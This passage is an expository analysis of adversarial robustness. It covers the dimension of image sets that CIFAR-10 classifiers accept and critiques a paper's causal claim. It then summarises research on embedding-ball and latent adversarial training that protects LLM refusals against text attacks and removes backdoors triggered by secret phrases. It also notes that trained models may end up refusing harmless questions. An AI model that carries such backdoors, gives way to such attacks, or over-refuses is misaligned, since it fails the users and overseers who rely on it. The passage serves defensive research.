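The ratio is 10 if ten components have equal variance and the rest have none, and 3,072 if all 3,072 components have equal variance. The other estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. On a d-dimensional set, the second distance exceeds t times the first with probability 1/t^d, so the two distances become nearly equal as d grows. Like other neighbour-based estimates, this one is too low in high dimensions, so the paper treats its high values as lower limits.

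| CIFAR-10 images | Participation ratio | Neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Accepted by an ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Accepted by the most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 |

Ball training thus reduces the participation ratio by a factor of 12, but leaves it far above that of real images. The gap also appears on ImageNet, where a standard ResNet-50 has a participation ratio above 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, accepts an equally varied set of noise images for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters.

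Strictly, every one of these sets has the full 3,072 dimensions, however robust the network. This is because a network's confidence changes continuously, so any image just inside the set has a small ball of other accepted images around it. The estimates describe how the samples are spread, which depends on where the search began. Uniform noise varies equally in all directions, so its participation ratio is close to 3,072. With an ordinary network, the search stops after a very short move and the samples keep nearly all of the starting noise, whereas with a robust network the search has to move far and much of the noise disappears. The figure of 3,060 largely restates the real finding that an ordinary network will classify almost any static as a cat after a tiny change.

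The paper explains how dimension could cause fragility with a model in which the accepted set is an ellipsoid. The ellipsoid extends in d of the D pixel directions and has its centre c at a random point. In each coordinate, the difference between a random image and c has variance 1/6. In the D − d directions where the ellipsoid has no extent, all of that difference remains. In the other d directions the total difference has length about √(d/6), and the ellipsoid covers a part of it equal to its average radius R. The expected squared distance is therefore about

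(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)².

With D = 3,072, this is about 509 for a 20-dimensional ellipsoid. In a simulation with axes chosen to match the estimated volume for an ordinary network, the value falls to about 50 at full dimension. The formula gives about 11 there because it uses a single average radius, which doesn't account for the ellipsoid's short axes. The model predicts the direction of the effect correctly but not its size. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, or 14 times the usual ℓ2 radius, and ordinary networks fail at much smaller distances.

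Salvatore and colleagues then examined 18 CIFAR-10 networks with ℓ∞ robust accuracies from 0% to about 74%. As robust accuracy rose, both dimension estimates fell and the search had to move farther from random noise. Distances from natural images of other classes closely tracked those from noise but were slightly shorter. But the decline in dimension was uneven. One network with 43% robust accuracy still had participation ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, depending on the class, and its samples looked like noise. Recognisable animals appeared only in the most robust networks, and only for the classes with the lowest ratios. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, these were the horse, dog and deer, with ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

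The paper infers that robustness requires a lower dimension. The correlation cannot establish this, because nobody trained a network to lower the dimension and then checked its robustness. Ball training makes confidence change slowly with the input, which by itself would lengthen the search and remove more of the starting noise. Both measurements could therefore be effects of the same training. The confidence threshold of 0.9 is also a problem, because it selects images that are typical for an ordinary network but unusually extreme for a robust one. Ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident on test images, while robust ones are typically 60–70% confident on those they classify correctly.

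Rival explanations predict similar correlations. Superposition also falls with adversarial training, but Gorton and Lewis could vary it directly in their small model. The corresponding experiment for the accepted set would train a network with a penalty on the set's dimension, using no altered images, and then attack the network.

Having fewer dimensions would not be enough if they were the wrong ones. Salvatore and colleagues compared the main directions of variation in the accepted images with those in natural images. For the most robust networks, the two sets of directions matched only slightly better than chance. Their samples did become smoother, with more of the variation in broad patterns and less in fine detail, as in natural images. Ball training therefore makes the images a network accepts as members of a class more like real ones in some respects, but most of the difference remains.

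### Balls around text in language models

Balls match the possible inputs less well for language models than for images. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and converts each into a vector called an embedding. If the list has 32,000 tokens and each embedding has 4,096 numbers, there are about 10⁴⁵ prompts of ten tokens, each a single point in a space of 40,960 dimensions. A finite set of points has no volume, so a random point in a ball around a prompt's embeddings has probability 0 of corresponding to any text. If the radius is smaller than the distance from each token's embedding to its nearest neighbour, the original prompt is the only text of that length in the ball.

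There are finitely many prompts of a given length, so they can also produce only finitely many internal activations, the vectors that a model computes between its input and its output. Nearly every point in a ball around one of these vectors is therefore a state that no prompt of that length produces.

Training on points in a ball around a text's embeddings takes less computation than training on the worst texts, because a search in the ball can follow the gradient, while a search over texts means trying many discrete replacements. There is also reason to expect some robustness to changes in the text itself. If training limits how fast the output changes with the embeddings, replacing one token with another can change the output by at most that rate times the distance between their embeddings. But the limit may not hold that far outside the ball, and an adversary can also add tokens or rewrite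 the whole request. Training on perturbed activations might help for a somewhat different reason, which is that a disguised request may produce an internal state close to that of the plain request, even if the two texts share few words.

In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on embedding balls protects models against attacks in real text. They trained five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests even when an attack altered the embeddings. The models became substantially more robust to three kinds of text attack not used in training, and largely kept their general abilities. One version of the method preserves usefulness by also training on ordinary conversations. Xhonneux and colleagues warn that multiple-choice exams can miss a loss of usefulness, since a model may still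 pass them while refusing harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024), applied perturbations from a ball to the model's activations instead of its inputs. The trained models resisted harmful requests better than a strong earlier defence trained on text attacks, with orders of magnitude less computation. The method also helped to remove backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a secret phrase, without knowing the phrase, which a search through text could not easily have done. The points in the ball that no text can produce are useful here because they let training disturb a behaviour whose real trigger is unknown.

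Later work suggests that training on balls alone leaves many real texts uncovered. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) combines rewritten prompts with changes to their embeddings, so each ball is centred on a text an adversary might send. The paper counts a request as a failure if any of several attacks succeeds. By this stricter measure, earlier defences failed on more than 50% of requests and MixAT on fewer than 20%. Training with MixAT takes about as much compute as training with methods that change only the embeddings.

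Restricting the adversary to natural language would be unsafe, because anyone can type a meaningless string of tokens into a chatbot. Salvatore and colleagues conjecture that, for any word, there are exponentially many such strings after which a language model would rate that word as likely to come next, much as an image network classifies static as a cat. They have not measured this. If they are right, a language model has to handle far more inputs than the texts people ordinarily write, but those inputs are still only a vanishingly small fraction of the balls used in training.
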